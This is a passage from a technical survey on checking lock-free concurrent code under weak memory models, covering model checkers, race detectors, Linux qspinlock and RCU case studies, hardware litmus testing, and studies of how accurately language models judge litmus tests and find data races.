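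Dartagnan instead uses bounded model checking. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and translates the program, the memory model and the negation of the desired property into one logical formula. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula. Any it finds describe an execution that breaks the property, and if none exist, the property holds within the bound. The running time depends on the solver and is hard to predict from the length of the code. Like herd7, Dartagnan reads the memory model from a file, so a user can change a rule and rerun the same check.

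Both tools need a harness, a small client program that calls the code under test and states what should be true. For a stack, the harness might have one thread push and another pop, and assert that every popped value was once pushed. RELINCHE, which Golovin, Kokologiannakis and Vafeiadis presented in 2025, removes the need to write much of this. It checks linearizability, the usual standard of correctness for lock-free data structures, which requires every operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its call and its return. The user supplies the structure and a reference version whose operations are atomic, and RELINCHE covers every client program with at most a given number of calls.

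On standard benchmarks that number was 7 to 9, and the weak-memory bugs it found needed 4 to 7 calls. This is enough for many faults, but only just enough for some. The ABA failure described in the first section takes seven calls: two pushes to fill the stack, three pops, another push, and one more pop to touch the freed node.

### Why the search is expensive

Better engineering can't remove the computational burden altogether. *How Hard is Weak-Memory Testing?* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) studies consistency testing, the problem of deciding whether a given memory model could have produced a record of what each thread read and wrote, including the values.

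"How Hard Is Weak-Memory Testing?" proves that checking whether a memory model allows a recorded execution is NP-complete for release and acquire accesses, even if the numbers of threads, locations and values are fixed and only the length of the record grows. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. The problem is also NP-complete for IBM's Power processors, and for relaxed C++ accesses under the common extra rule that program order and reads-from edges may not form a cycle. With fixed numbers of threads and locations, it takes only polynomial time under sequential consistency, TSO and PSO, and for relaxed accesses without the extra rule.

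The record omits which write each read took its value from and the order in which the writes to each location took effect, and working these out is the hard part. Once a graph includes both, checking it against the rules is quick. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that model checkers may do better by exploring such graphs directly, as GenMC does, but the number of graphs can grow exponentially. The result concerns worst cases and does not make a specific counterexample hard to check.

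### Detectors that watch a running program

For programs too large to explore exhaustively, engineers use detectors that observe real runs. The best known, ThreadSanitizer, comes with the Clang and GCC compilers and adds a check to every memory access. It keeps a record for each thread of how far that thread has synchronised with each of the others, and updates it at every release and acquire. It reports a race if two conflicting accesses occur and neither thread's record covers the other's access. Clang's documentation gives a typical slowdown of 5 to 15 times and a memory use of 5 to 10 times the original, which is acceptable for large test suites.

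ThreadSanitizer determines ordering from the source code, not from the processor. It can therefore catch the faulty push on an x86 machine, where the failure itself could not happen, as long as one thread in the test pops a node that another has pushed. But it detects data races, and a program whose shared variables are all atomic has none. In message passing with only relaxed atomics, ThreadSanitizer would report nothing, and the old data would appear only if the hardware happened to produce it.

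C11Tester, by Luo and Demsky, closes part of this gap. It schedules the threads itself and chooses which of the permitted writes each atomic read returns, including older ones, so it can produce the bad message-passing result on any machine. It chooses at random, so a run that reports no errors covers only the executions it tried.

The Linux kernel has its own data-race detector, the Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer (KCSAN). It pauses briefly at a sample of memory accesses and checks whether another processor accesses the same location during the pause. It can also look for missing barriers by simulating a delayed access and checking for conflicts until the next suitable barrier. It cannot simulate early reads, so it misses faults that depend on them. According to the kernel's documentation, a machine with 8 processors takes about five times as long to boot with KCSAN's default settings. Sampling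 keeps the slowdown tolerable, but a run with no reports provides little evidence about code that the workload seldom reaches.

### Two reports about the Linux kernel's spinlock

In 2025, kernel developers discussed two suspected ordering faults in the same few lines of qspinlock, the lock that Linux uses in many of its most sensitive places. One report included an execution from a model checker, while the other had only a crash dump and a guess at the cause.

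Haas (2025), in *[RFC] Potential problem in qspinlock due to mixed-size accesses*, wrote on 12 June that the Dartagnan tool, once extended to handle accesses of different sizes, reported failures of synchronisation, mutual exclusion and progress in qspinlock. An earlier check by the same group had ignored access sizes.

The lock fits in one 32-bit word. One half shows whether a thread holds the lock or is about to take it. The other half, the tail, identifies the last thread in the queue. A thread joins the queue by swapping its own identity into the tail with a relaxed 16-bit operation. It then reads the whole word to see whether the lock is free and nobody else is waiting. Arm's memory model let this 32-bit read behave like two 16-bit reads, one of which could happen before the swap. The trouble then unfolds as follows:

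1. Thread 2 reads the first half of the word early and sees a free lock.
2. Thread 3, the only thread in the queue, takes the lock and clears the tail.
3. Thread 2 swaps itself into the tail and finds that the queue was empty.
4. Thread 2 reads the second half and sees itself at the end of the queue.

Thread 2 now has a value that shows the lock as free with no other threads contending for it, although thread 3 holds the lock. Thread 2 tries to take the lock with a compare-and-swap. If thread 3 has released the lock by then, the compare-and-swap succeeds, but no acquire guarantees that thread 2 sees what thread 3 wrote. If thread 3 still holds the lock, the compare-and-swap fails. The code takes that failure to mean that another thread has queued behind thread 2, so thread 2 marks the lock as its own and waits for that thread. If no other thread ever queues, thread 2 waits forever. If a fourth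 thread does queue, threads 2 and 3 end up in the critical section together.

Will Deacon, who maintains the kernel's Arm code, doubted that this could happen on a real chip. The swap is an atomic read-modify-write and the later read is an acquire, and Arm already kept such a pair in order when both accesses were the same size. Deacon suggested tightening the memory model rather than changing the kernel. Alan Stern, another developer in the discussion, was surprised to learn that a processor can split a 32-bit read in two, and wondered whether enough was known about different chips to agree on rules for this behavior.

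The first trial of a tighter rule seemed to fail, as Dartagnan still reported violations. According to the follow-up messages, Hernán Ponce de León had run the check with the kernel's generic version of the waiting read instead of the Arm version. With the Arm version, the new rule removed every violation. Arm later strengthened its memory model, and on 17 December Haas reported that Dartagnan no longer found any violations and that the kernel needed no patch. The counterexample had been correct under the June rules, but those rules allowed behavior that Arm was not willing to allow in its processors.

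The other report arrived in September. A few Arm machines had locked up after running for over a year, and a developer, Yu Peng, proposed replacing the relaxed operations in qspinlock with fully ordered ones. Yu Peng suspected that one processor had swapped itself into the queue's tail, and that the lock's owner had missed the change and reset the lock word without waking the waiting processor. Peter Zijlstra, who maintains the kernel's locks, refused the patch, writing, "We do not apply patches based on suspicion."

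Deacon gave a better reason to doubt the diagnosis. The crash dump showed a lock word of zero while processor 83 was still waiting in the queue. Both suspect operations are atomic read-modify-writes on the same location, which always happen one after the other, whatever memory ordering they use. If the owner's compare-and-swap had come after the swap, it would have failed because the tail had changed. If it had come before, the swap would have written last, leaving the identity of processor 83 in the lock word. Neither order leaves a zero, so a missing barrier alone did not explain the dump. Deacon asked whether adding barriers had made the problem go away, and suggested checking for corrupted memory. For example, a processor number misread as −1 would have made the thread write a tail of zero.

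The September diagnosis is wrong because it violates one rule about atomic operations, which a memory-model tool applies automatically to every execution it checks. A hurried reviewer might well accept the diagnosis, since the code does use `relaxed`, the machines were Arm, and the explanation resembles many real bugs.

### What a clean result leaves out

The June case also shows that the result depends on the set-up. Dartagnan reported the failure of mutual exclusion only with four or more threads. Four were enough only because Haas had removed the lock's fast path, the short route a thread takes when no other thread wants the lock. With the fast path in place, it takes one more thread to force the others into the queue. A harness with three threads, which might seem enough, would have missed the lock's worst failure. An engineer or a language model could make this mistake. The wrong header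 file in the follow-up shows that the tool may also not be checking the code that ships.

The result depends just as much on which property is checked. According to Haas, making the final compare-and-swap an acquire removes every safety violation that Dartagnan finds with three threads, but thread 2 can still wait forever for a newcomer. Someone who checked only safety, with three threads, would have approved a repair that still let the machine hang. GenMC likewise checks a stack only for the errors on its built-in list and for whatever the harness asserts, so a stack whose pop sometimes loses an item will pass if no assertion counts the items.

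A memory model that is too strict hides bugs. *Episodic Loops* (Kissig, Richards and Batty, 2026) gives an example involving RCU (read-copy-update), a technique in which readers take no lock and writers delay freeing old data until the readers have finished. The paper examines a variant that other researchers had already verified. Each thread raises a flag while it uses the shared object and lowers it afterwards. To change the object, a thread reads it, prepares an updated copy, and uses a compare-and-swap to replace the object with the copy. It then waits for the other threads' flags to go down and frees the old object. If the compare-and-swap fails, the thread lowers its flag, raises it again and retries.

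The bug arises when the compare-and-swap fails, because it then writes nothing and has no release effect. The write that lowers the flag is relaxed, so nothing orders the thread's earlier read of the old object before that write. Another thread can see the lowered flag and free the object, and the delayed read then accesses freed memory. Making the write that lowers the flag a release fixes the bug.

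The earlier verification used the RC11z memory model, which does not let a read be delayed past a later write in this way. Its proof was valid for that model but did not cover this execution. In Su and Colvin's comparison, Arm, RISC-V and C are looser and all permit load buffering, the litmus test outcome in which each of two threads reads a value that the other writes later in its own program order. GenMC's default memory model, RC11, also forbids load buffering, so a clean run under the default settings would not cover such executions either.

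Kissig and colleagues stress that they found no fault in the Linux kernel's own RCU, which uses stronger synchronisation. But the pattern is common, and in Linux 5.6 they counted 238 of 1,274 compare-and-swap calls inside retry loops. These loops are hard for tools to check because they can fail any number of times. Earlier work discarded the failed rounds on the grounds that they have no lasting effect. Kissig and colleagues show that if no information passes from one round to the next, and some further conditions hold, a tool can treat all rounds alike and still keep the search finite. Their tool reproduces the bug, and they have machine-checked proofs that a minimal version can reach it and that the repaired version cannot. They have not yet extended those proofs to the whole algorithm.

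A memory model that is too loose produces alarms about executions no chip performs, as with qspinlock. Running litmus tests on hardware can show whether a model is too loose or too strict. Alglave and colleagues found that an earlier formal model of Power forbade results that Power chips produce. Their tests on Arm chips also exposed a behaviour that Arm later acknowledged as a hardware bug.

Nagarajan ran the newest such tests on Apple's M1 and M2 processors, repeating each of 936 litmus tests 600 million times on both machines. Some tests ran every thread under Arm's rules, some ran every thread under TSO, which Apple's chips can switch on for individual threads, and others mixed the two. No forbidden result appeared. Anthropic's Claude helped to write the tests and the herd files. Nagarajan checked those files against herd's own Arm model on all 135 tests that used only Arm's rules, and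 the verdicts agreed every time.

Both machines were slightly stricter than Arm requires. For instance, they never performed a later write before an earlier read, and two barriers that need only order earlier reads worked as full barriers. The RCU fault occurs only if a read is delayed past a later write, so it would probably never appear on these chips unless the compiler did the reordering. A programmer who tests only on a Mac could therefore conclude that the code is fine even though it could fail on another Arm chip.

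The tests also show that a long run without failures can be weak evidence that a failure cannot happen. When only the reader in message passing had a barrier, the M2 produced no old data in the first 600 million runs, but did so 26 times in a second batch. Another permitted result, involving an acquire swap, did not appear on either machine in 600 million runs, but later appeared 34 times in 100 billion runs on the M2 under macOS. Nagarajan had nearly concluded from its earlier absence that the hardware prevented it.

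The last gap is compilation, because GenMC checks LLVM's intermediate code and not the machine instructions the compiler produces from it. Téléchat, a tool by Luke Geeson and Lee Smith, tests this step. It compiles a small concurrent C program, then uses herd to compute the possible results of the source under C's memory model and of the compiled code under the processor's memory model. If the compiled code can produce a result that the source can't, the compiler has a bug.

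One bug it found was in the code LLVM generates for Arm. If a program ignored the value returned by an atomic exchange, the compiler wrote that value to the zero register, which discards it. Arm's read barriers don't treat such an instruction as a read, so a later read could be reordered before the exchange despite the barrier in the source. GenMC or herd7 would have correctly approved the source code, because the compiler introduced the bug.

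The RCU failure can occur without a compiler bug, because C++ allows all three reorderings that cause it. Kissig and colleagues report that a production compiler already performs two of them.

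## How accurately language models judge litmus tests

Litmus tests are the easiest weak-memory problems to give a language model because each is a few lines long and has an exact answer. A model that gets them wrong is a poor choice to review a lock-free queue, although getting them right would not show that it could review one.

Only two researchers, Jain and Purandare, seem to have published accuracy figures. In *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs* (2025), they gave 25 litmus tests to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large 2. Those models are now long out of date, but a 2026 follow-up added newer ones, up to GPT-5.

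### The tests and the questions

The 25 tests come from a published Arm collection. Jain and Purandare turned each into a C++ program of 38 to 74 lines that starts the threads, waits for them to finish, and checks an assertion that fails if the unwanted outcome has occurred. They removed the comments and sent each program to the language models with five questions, one at a time:

1. What does the program do?
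2. Does it have a potential data race?
3. Does it have a potential deadlock?
4. Does the assertion always hold, or can it fail?
5. How do relaxed memory models such as TSO and PSO affect the program's behaviour?

For the first four questions, the atomic operations used C++'s default memory order, sequential consistency. For the fifth, every read and write was relaxed, and some programs had barriers between them.

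Because language models seldom reply with a plain yes or no, Jain and Purandare read every answer and decided which verdict it gave. For question 5, they also judged the explanation. They took the correct verdicts from Nidhugg, a model checker that supports sequential consistency, TSO and PSO, and checked them by hand. They ran Nidhugg under sequential consistency for question 4 and under PSO for question 5.

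### The 2025 scores

On question 5, the paper reports an accuracy of 0.72 for GPT-4, 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.56 for GPT-4o, 0.52 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.40 for Mistral Large 2. Not all of these totals match the test-by-test results in the same table. The rows show 19 correct verdicts for GPT-4, an accuracy of 0.76. Mistral's totals imply that 15 of the assertions could fail, while the rows and the other models' totals imply 14.

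Failure is possible in 14 of the 25 tests, so answering "it can fail" every time would score 56 per cent, the same as GPT-4o. GPT-4 judged 19 tests correctly, but with so few tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 89 per cent, and its lower end is only just above the score from always giving the same answer.

Question 4 gives reason to doubt even this lead. It uses the same tests with sequentially consistent operations, so none of the assertions can fail. A reviewer who understood memory orders would predict 14 failures on question 5 and none on question 4.

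| | Failures predicted, question 4 | Failures predicted, question 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 22 | 20 or 21 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25 | 16 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 | 4 |

(GPT-4's second figure depends on whether one trusts the rows or the totals.)

GPT-4 predicted failure for most of the tests in both forms, so it got only 3 answers right on question 4 but ranked first on question 5, where more than half the assertions can fail. GPT-4o did respond to the change but was bad at telling which tests it affected, predicting failure for 10 of the 14 assertions that could fail and 7 of the 11 that could not. Mistral Large 2 predicted failure less often on question 5, when it should have done so more often. Some of these shifts may come from the wording, since question 4 asks about the assertion and question 5 doesn't mention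 it.

The models' explanations were correct less often than their verdicts. The table's rows show that GPT-4 gave a correct explanation for 6 of its 19 correct verdicts, and GPT-4o for 4 of its 14. If a verdict counts only when its explanation is correct, GPT-4 scores 6 out of 25 and GPT-4o scores 4.

According to Jain and Purandare, the better language models usually described correctly the reordering that TSO and PSO allow within a thread. But when they applied it to a program, they attributed the failure to reordering between threads. Some also allowed two reads to be reordered under PSO, which PSO forbids. None of the five models produced an execution that showed a thread's own operations taking effect out of order, which a maintainer would need as a counterexample.

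### Two tests in detail

The 2+2W test has four writes. Thread 1 writes 2 to `x` and then 1 to `y`. Thread 2 writes 3 to `y` and then 4 to `x`. The assertion fails if `x` ends as 2 and `y` as 3.

Under sequential consistency it can't fail. For `x` to end as 2, thread 1 must write to it after thread 2 has written 4, and by then thread 2 has already written to `y`. Thread 1's own write to `y` comes later still, so `y` ends as 1. TSO also keeps each thread's writes in order, so the same argument applies. Under PSO, thread 1's write to `y` can overtake its write to `x`:

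1. Thread 1's 1 reaches `y`.
2. Thread 2 writes 3 to `y` and 4 to `x`.
3. Thread 1's 2 reaches `x`, and the assertion fails.

The program has only four candidate executions because it writes to each location twice and reads nothing before the final check.

Mistral Large 2's answer relied on the claim that if `x` is 2 then `y` must be 1, which is true only if the writes stay in order. GPT-4o's answer correctly described how PSO lets a thread's stores appear out of order, but still called the assertion safe because the operations were atomic. GPT-4's verdict for PSO was right. Its answer covered the two cases in which one thread finishes before the other starts, then stated without explanation that reordering made other combinations of values possible. It left out the fact that TSO rules out the combination in question. The answer printed for GPT-3.5-turbo refers to a third thread and barriers,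 which the program does not have, so either the language model hallucinated them or the answer belongs to another test.

The other printed example, CoRW, tests coherence. Thread 1 writes 1 to `x`, reads `x` back, and sets `a` to 1 if it read 2. Thread 2 writes 2 to `x`. The assertion fails if `x` and `a` both end as 1. No memory model considered here permits that, because if thread 1 reads 2 after writing 1, then 2 is the newer value and `x` ends as 2.

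When asked whether this program had a data race, Mistral Large 2 described that sequence and concluded that `x` and `a` could both end as 1, even though the last write in the sequence was 2. GPT-4o mistakenly listed thread 1's read before its write. In the program it described, thread 1 could read 2 and then overwrite it with 1, so the assertion could fail even under sequential consistency.

On question 5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each misjudged three of the four coherence tests. These are the most informative errors in the study because the right answer is the same under any memory model the question might refer to.

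### The 2026 results

Jain and Purandare presented the follow-up, *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs*, in March 2026 at SANER, a software engineering conference. They again used 25 Arm litmus tests, and the language models now included OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 and the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 did best under sequential consistency, followed by o1. Under weak memory models, o1 did best but still made errors, and all the language models struggled.

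The abstract gives this ranking without scores. "Short of 100 per cent" could mean 24 correct answers or 16, and a maintainer would treat a reviewer that got 24 right very differently from one that got 16.

Unlike GPT-4, both o1 and GPT-5 reason at length before they answer. This should help with litmus tests, which a person would also solve by working through the executions. GPT-5's worse result than o1 under weak memory is harder to explain, since GPT-5 is the newer model. With 25 tests, one or two answers could change which model ranked higher. If the follow-up kept the original question, grading could also have affected the result, because a careful answer that separates TSO from PSO is hard to score as a single verdict.

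As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study of how accurately later language models judge litmus tests. *DRPBench*, a newer benchmark, measures how well language models predict data races, not weak-memory outcomes. The available scores therefore cover only older models. Today's best language models could plausibly get all 25 right.

### How the study's weaknesses affect the conclusion

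The most serious weakness is that question 5 covers two memory models at once. *Memory DisOrder* (2026), a paper on leaking information through memory reordering, describes six classic tests that show why this matters. In each, two threads access the same two locations in opposite orders, and the unwanted outcome can occur if the memory model lets at least one thread swap its two operations.

| Test | One thread | Other thread | TSO | PSO | Arm, plain accesses |
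|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store buffering | write, read | write, read | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| R | write, write | write, read | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Message passing | write, write | read, read | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| S | write, write | read, write | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| 2+2W | write, write | write, write | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
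| Load buffering | read, write | read, write | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

TSO and PSO disagree on three of the six. Going by the names of Jain and Purandare's tests, at least seven of the 14 outcomes that PSO permits are impossible under TSO. GPT-4 judged all 14 correctly under PSO, so grading its answers against TSO instead would lower its score from 19 to at most 12. The answers could also be graded against the rules of C++, the language of the programs, which let relaxed writes be reordered on any processor. The exact scores therefore mean little, but the coherence errors and the wrong explanations still count as mistakes.

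Judging these Arm tests by PSO's rules seems to give the right answers for Arm too. Arm permits every reordering that PSO does. To judge by the test names, the 11 impossible outcomes either break coherence or have a barrier in every thread that needs one, so Arm also forbids them. However, the set lacks tests on which Arm and PSO disagree. The paper's description of the tests mentions load buffering and message passing, but neither name is on the list. A useful addition would be message passing with a barrier only in the writer. Arm allows the reader to see the flag and then read old data, but PSO forbids this because it keeps the reader's two reads in order.

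The tests for question 5 also contain no acquire or release operations, so a perfect score on them would not show that a language model could find the wrong memory order in the Treiber stack's push.

This selection also makes the set easier than it looks. Seven of the tests have no barriers, seven lack a barrier in one thread, seven have all the barriers they need, and four test coherence. Only the 14 tests in the first two groups can fail. Someone who knew nothing about PSO could get all 25 right by predicting failure whenever a thread with two operations has no barrier between them, except where the outcome concerns a single location. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower than this rule would, but a newer language model could get a perfect score just by checking for barriers.

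Memorisation has a similar effect. The tests have been in the research literature for many years, and surveys print tables of which processors permit which outcomes. Su and Colvin, for example, list the verdicts for store buffering, load buffering and message passing under five memory models. Removing a program's comments does little to hide which test it is, since two threads that each write one variable and read the other are recognisable as store buffering whatever names the program uses. Jain and Purandare put their programs and the language models' answers online, and later language models may have trained on them.

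According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), that better-known set of programming tasks has become increasingly contaminated, and the company now recommends a different one. Contamination would raise scores on litmus tests, so it can't explain the poor results of 2025, but it would make good results from a 2026 language model harder to believe. Jain and Purandare suspect that the older language models had seen too little material on weak memory. The training data could be both contaminated and too sparse if it held many statements of the rules and the famous verdicts but few worked executions.

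The hand grading adds some noise. In eight of the 25 tests, at least one language model's answer to question 5 did not address the assertion, but the paper still counted it as a verdict. The study reports only one verdict per question, so it does not show whether a second run would give the same answer.

The language models were tested without tools, and one that can run herd7 might do much better. The paper's conclusion that language models do worse than specialised tools follows partly from its design, because one of those tools supplied the correct answers.

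### A better benchmark

A decisive evaluation would use newly generated litmus tests with verdicts from herd7. Su and Colvin note that several tools generate litmus tests from a formal memory model, and Nagarajan has published most of the other necessary parts: 936 tests for Apple's chips, the script that generates them, each test's verdict under each memory model, and a command that recomputes the verdicts. A language model trained before November 2026 is unlikely to have seen the verdicts for the tests that mix Arm's rules with TSO.

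Each question should specify one memory model and one final state, and the language model should judge whether that state is possible. The questions should come in pairs with opposite answers. One pair could be message passing with a release write and the same program with a relaxed write, using an acquire read in both. Another could be 2+2W under TSO and under PSO. If a language model scores only when it answers both questions in a pair correctly, random guessing earns a quarter of the points on average, while always answering "possible" earns none.

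A program could also grade a language model's reasons. A model that answers "possible" would have to supply an execution, including the source of each read and the order of the writes to each location. One that answers "impossible" would have to show which rule each candidate execution breaks. The smallest tests often have only one candidate that ends in the state the test asks about. GPT-4's answer on 2+2W would have failed this check because it contained no execution.

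To measure memorisation, the benchmark could include three versions of each problem: a famous test; the same test with new variable names, values and thread order; and a newly generated test of the same size. If accuracy drops from the first version to the second, the model was probably recalling the text. If it drops from the second to the third, the model was more likely recognising a familiar pattern, unless the new tests are harder.

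herd7 reads its rules from a file, so the memory model does not have to be a real one. There are four ordered pairs of reads and writes that a memory model might let a thread swap, which gives 16 simple memory models. Sequential consistency, TSO, PSO and plain Arm accesses account for four. Combined with the six classic tests, the 16 give 96 questions. Suppose, for example, that a thread may swap two reads to different locations but nothing else. Message passing can then return old data and store buffering can't return two zeros, the reverse of TSO. A language model that had merely memorised the verdicts for x86 would get both wrong.

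A perfect score on 25 tests is compatible with a true error rate of up to 11 per cent, while a perfect score on 1,000 independent tests would lower that limit to about 0.3 per cent. A thousand variations on six patterns would not be independent, so the generator should vary the number of threads, the number of operations, and the placement of barriers and memory orders. Reporting accuracy by test size would show where it starts to fall. Repeating each question, both verbatim and reworded, would show how consistent the answers are.

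Running the benchmark with and without herd7 would separate two abilities. The language model has to work out the executions itself without the tool, but when it can use the tool, it mainly has to translate the program and the question correctly, which it can also get wrong. Each run should use newly generated tests, since published tests may end up in the training data of the next language models.

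## How well language models find races in longer programs

Litmus tests are far shorter than most code that needs review. Larger studies use programs of up to several hundred lines, but most of them test models on detecting data races rather than on weak memory. Knowing whether a program has a data race is enough to judge its memory orders in only some kinds of code.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and named races

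*DRPBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, requires the most detailed answers. It consists of 1,003 programs from SV-COMP, the competition for automatic verifiers, with 549 data races labelled by hand with the variable and lines involved. Language models must predict these races from the source code alone. Of the 15 tested, Gemini 3 with extended reasoning did best, with an F1 score of 74.89 per cent. Most scored below 60 per cent, and Llama 3 70B scored 8.80 per cent.

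An F1 of 74.89 per cent is compatible with very different numbers of missed races and false alarms. If the score pools all 549 races, Gemini 3 could have found every race but wasted a maintainer's time with about 370 false alarms, or raised no false alarms but found only about 330 races and missed about 220.

Yes-or-no questions about programs from the same competition produced much higher scores. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 50 programs with a race and 50 without, all under 400 lines and stripped of comments. Each model judged each program four times. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 193 of 200 judgments on the racy programs and 199 of 200 on the race-free ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the lowest score on the racy programs, at 37 per cent.

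Much of the difference probably comes from the labels. Suppose a program has a race on `count`, and a language model reports one on `total`. A yes-or-no test counts this as correct, but a test that checks the variable counts a false alarm and a miss. *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar gap with GPT-4 and other language models of the time. They were workable for yes-or-no answers but could not compete with conventional tools when they had to name the pair of accesses involved. Claude Opus 4.7 may also be better at this task than Gemini 3, and Bayer and colleagues used only single-file programs.

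The weaker language models did much worse on longer programs. Mistral Large 3 caught 54.5 per cent of the races overall but 12.5 per cent of those in programs of more than 100 lines, and Qwen3-Coder-30B caught none in those longer programs. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 94 per cent of the races in the longer programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught them all. However, the percentages imply that only eight of the racy programs were that long, too few to show how well either Claude model would do on a real code base.

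Bayer and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the 205 races that the 14 language models missed in one of the runs. In 106 cases, the model that missed the race had not considered the execution that causes it. In 72, it had described the problem correctly but dismissed it, often because the program would probably work in practice. Holter, Saan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sound Static Data Race Verification for C* that a verifier should report even these supposedly benign races, because a data race makes the behaviour of the whole C program undefined. A model could dismiss memory-order faults for the same reason, since many of them never cause a failure on x86.

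### Synchronisation that a program builds for itself

*DRPBench* identifies two main ways language models fail. The first, which it calls shared-variable distraction, is that they do worse when a variable appears many times. Ten accesses to one variable form 45 pairs, any of which could race. In a lock-free stack, every operation reads or writes `top`, often more than once.

Second, language models misunderstand synchronisation that doesn't use the standard methods. This matters more for lock-free code, which has to build its own synchronisation out of atomic operations.

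Locks allow a shortcut that lock-free code does not. Write locks(*a*) for the set of locks that a thread holds during access *a*. As Holter and colleagues explain, two accesses *a* and *b* to the same location cannot race if

locks(*a*) ∩ locks(*b*) ≠ ∅

When code uses locks, a reviewer can list the locks held at each access and check that the accesses share one, without working out which thread ran first. A Treiber stack uses no locks, so the reviewer has to find a chain of happens-before links instead, and those links depend on the memory orders.

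A home-made lock shows two ways to get this wrong. Here `busy` is atomic and `total` is an ordinary variable:

```cpp
while (busy.exchange(true, acquire)) {}  // wait until free
total = total + 1;
busy.store(false, release);              // the fault is "relaxed" here
```

A reviewer who looks only for calls to a lock library will see an unprotected `total` and raise a false alarm. One who recognises the loop as a lock will correctly pass this version, but may also pass it with `relaxed` in the last line. With that change, the loop still lets only one thread through at a time, but the next thread's acquire has no release to pair with, so the two updates of `total` race, and on Arm one can be lost. The two versions have the same structure, so the reviewer has to work out the memory ordering to tell them apart.

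Some SV-COMP programs are easier to review than real lock-free code because they put statements between a pair of special function calls that real lock-free code lacks. In their prompt, Bayer and colleagues told the language models to treat everything between those calls as a single uninterrupted step.

### Comparisons with race detectors and verifiers

A study presented at the Internetware conference in July 2026 reported better results for language models. It covered more than 3,950 files with over 1.4 million lines of code, taken from standard benchmarks, Linux kernel verification tasks and large real projects. The researchers tried direct questions, step-by-step reasoning and a multi-stage agent. They compared the best of these, the agent, with conventional tools, including ThreadSanitizer, which watches a running program, and OpenRace and SVF, which analyse code without running it. The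 agent had the highest F1, with much higher precision than the tools and similar recall, and didn't need to compile or run the code.

This is compatible with the modest scores on DRPBench, because a model can have the best F1 in a comparison without having a high one. Suppose a set of programs has 100 races. A conventional tool finds 75 of them and raises 75 false alarms, for an F1 of 60 per cent. A language model also finds 75 but raises only 25 false alarms, for an F1 of 75 per cent. The model would beat the tool, but it would get about the same score as Gemini 3 on DRPBench and still miss a quarter of the races.

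The Internetware study and DRPBench may also differ in what they count as a correct answer. The test script for DataRaceBench, a widely used set of small parallel programs, counts any report on a racy program as correct, whichever variable the report names. If the Internetware study also scored whole files, its task was easier than DRPBench's. Its staged workflow could also have helped, since an agent can list the shared variables first and then examine each one. But DRPBench tested agents too, and none beat Gemini 3.

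A language model could make fewer mistakes than these tools across thousands of files and still be unable to rule out a race in any one of them. An exhaustive model checker such as GenMC is a higher standard because it covers every permitted execution of its harness, whereas ThreadSanitizer's recall depends on the tests.

A sound verifier, which never passes a program that has a race, would be harder for a language model to beat. According to Holter and colleagues, the tools in SV-COMP 2023 together proved that 678 of 705 race-free programs (96 per cent) had no races. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well on a much smaller set of programs, but its answers were not proofs.

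The verifiers did far worse on real software. Holter and colleagues ran seven of them on 18 complete C programs that use locks. Five returned no result on any program, and the other two verified 2 of the 18. Holter and colleagues also found cases where leading verifiers, including their own, Goblint, reported racy code as safe. A language model would have given an answer for all 18 programs. That would help its F1, which counts no answer on a racy program as a miss, but a maintainer may prefer "unknown" to a wrong "safe".

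Another approach is to train a language model to imitate a race detector. Singh, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code*, ran ThreadSanitizer on programs written by language models and used the results to train four small open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On about 200 DataRaceBench programs, the models' accuracy rose from 54–67 per cent to 70–75 per cent. They may learn the detector's mistakes, because the training data labels a program clean if it has a race that did not occur in the test run.

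### Writing concurrent code

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 23 language models write concurrent programs. Each model got 115 problems, 43 from a textbook on Java concurrency and 72 variations. A program passed if it compiled and Java PathFinder, a model checker that explores the possible interleavings of a program's threads, found no errors within limits on time and depth.

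GPT-5 passed 89 of the 115 problems (77 per cent) on its first attempt, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 78 and Gemini 3 Pro with 76. Six of GPT-5's failures were race conditions and two were deadlocks. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is less certain than it looks, because a failure could also mean that Java PathFinder crashed or ran out of resources, as happened with 15 of Claude's programs and 4 of GPT-5's. If all of those programs were correct, the two models would tie at 93.

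Huang and colleagues examined 115 of the 829 programs that had passed, from all 23 language models, and found 9 that did not do what the problem asked. In one, each thread created its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share, so the threads never touched the same data and the program had no race.

CONCUR shows that leading language models of late 2025 still wrote some concurrent code with serious bugs, but not whether they would have found those bugs in review. A model writing code can choose a construct it knows well, such as one of Java's thread-safe collections, while a reviewer has to assess whatever the author chose. A model might write only simple, correct code and be unable to judge a lock-free queue, or it might recognise a mistake in someone else's code that it often makes itself.

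Repeated attempts also help more with writing code than with reviewing it. GPT-5 solved 105 of the problems (91 per cent) when a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Those extra attempts are useful if a model checker can pick out the correct program. Three conflicting verdicts on the same code are much less useful, because the maintainer doesn't know which one to believe.

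The results also provide little evidence about how well language models handle memory orders. Apart from a few rarely used methods, Java 8's atomic classes behave like C++'s sequentially consistent operations, so the models could seldom choose a weaker order. Java PathFinder also explores different interleavings but not the reorderings that a weak memory model permits.

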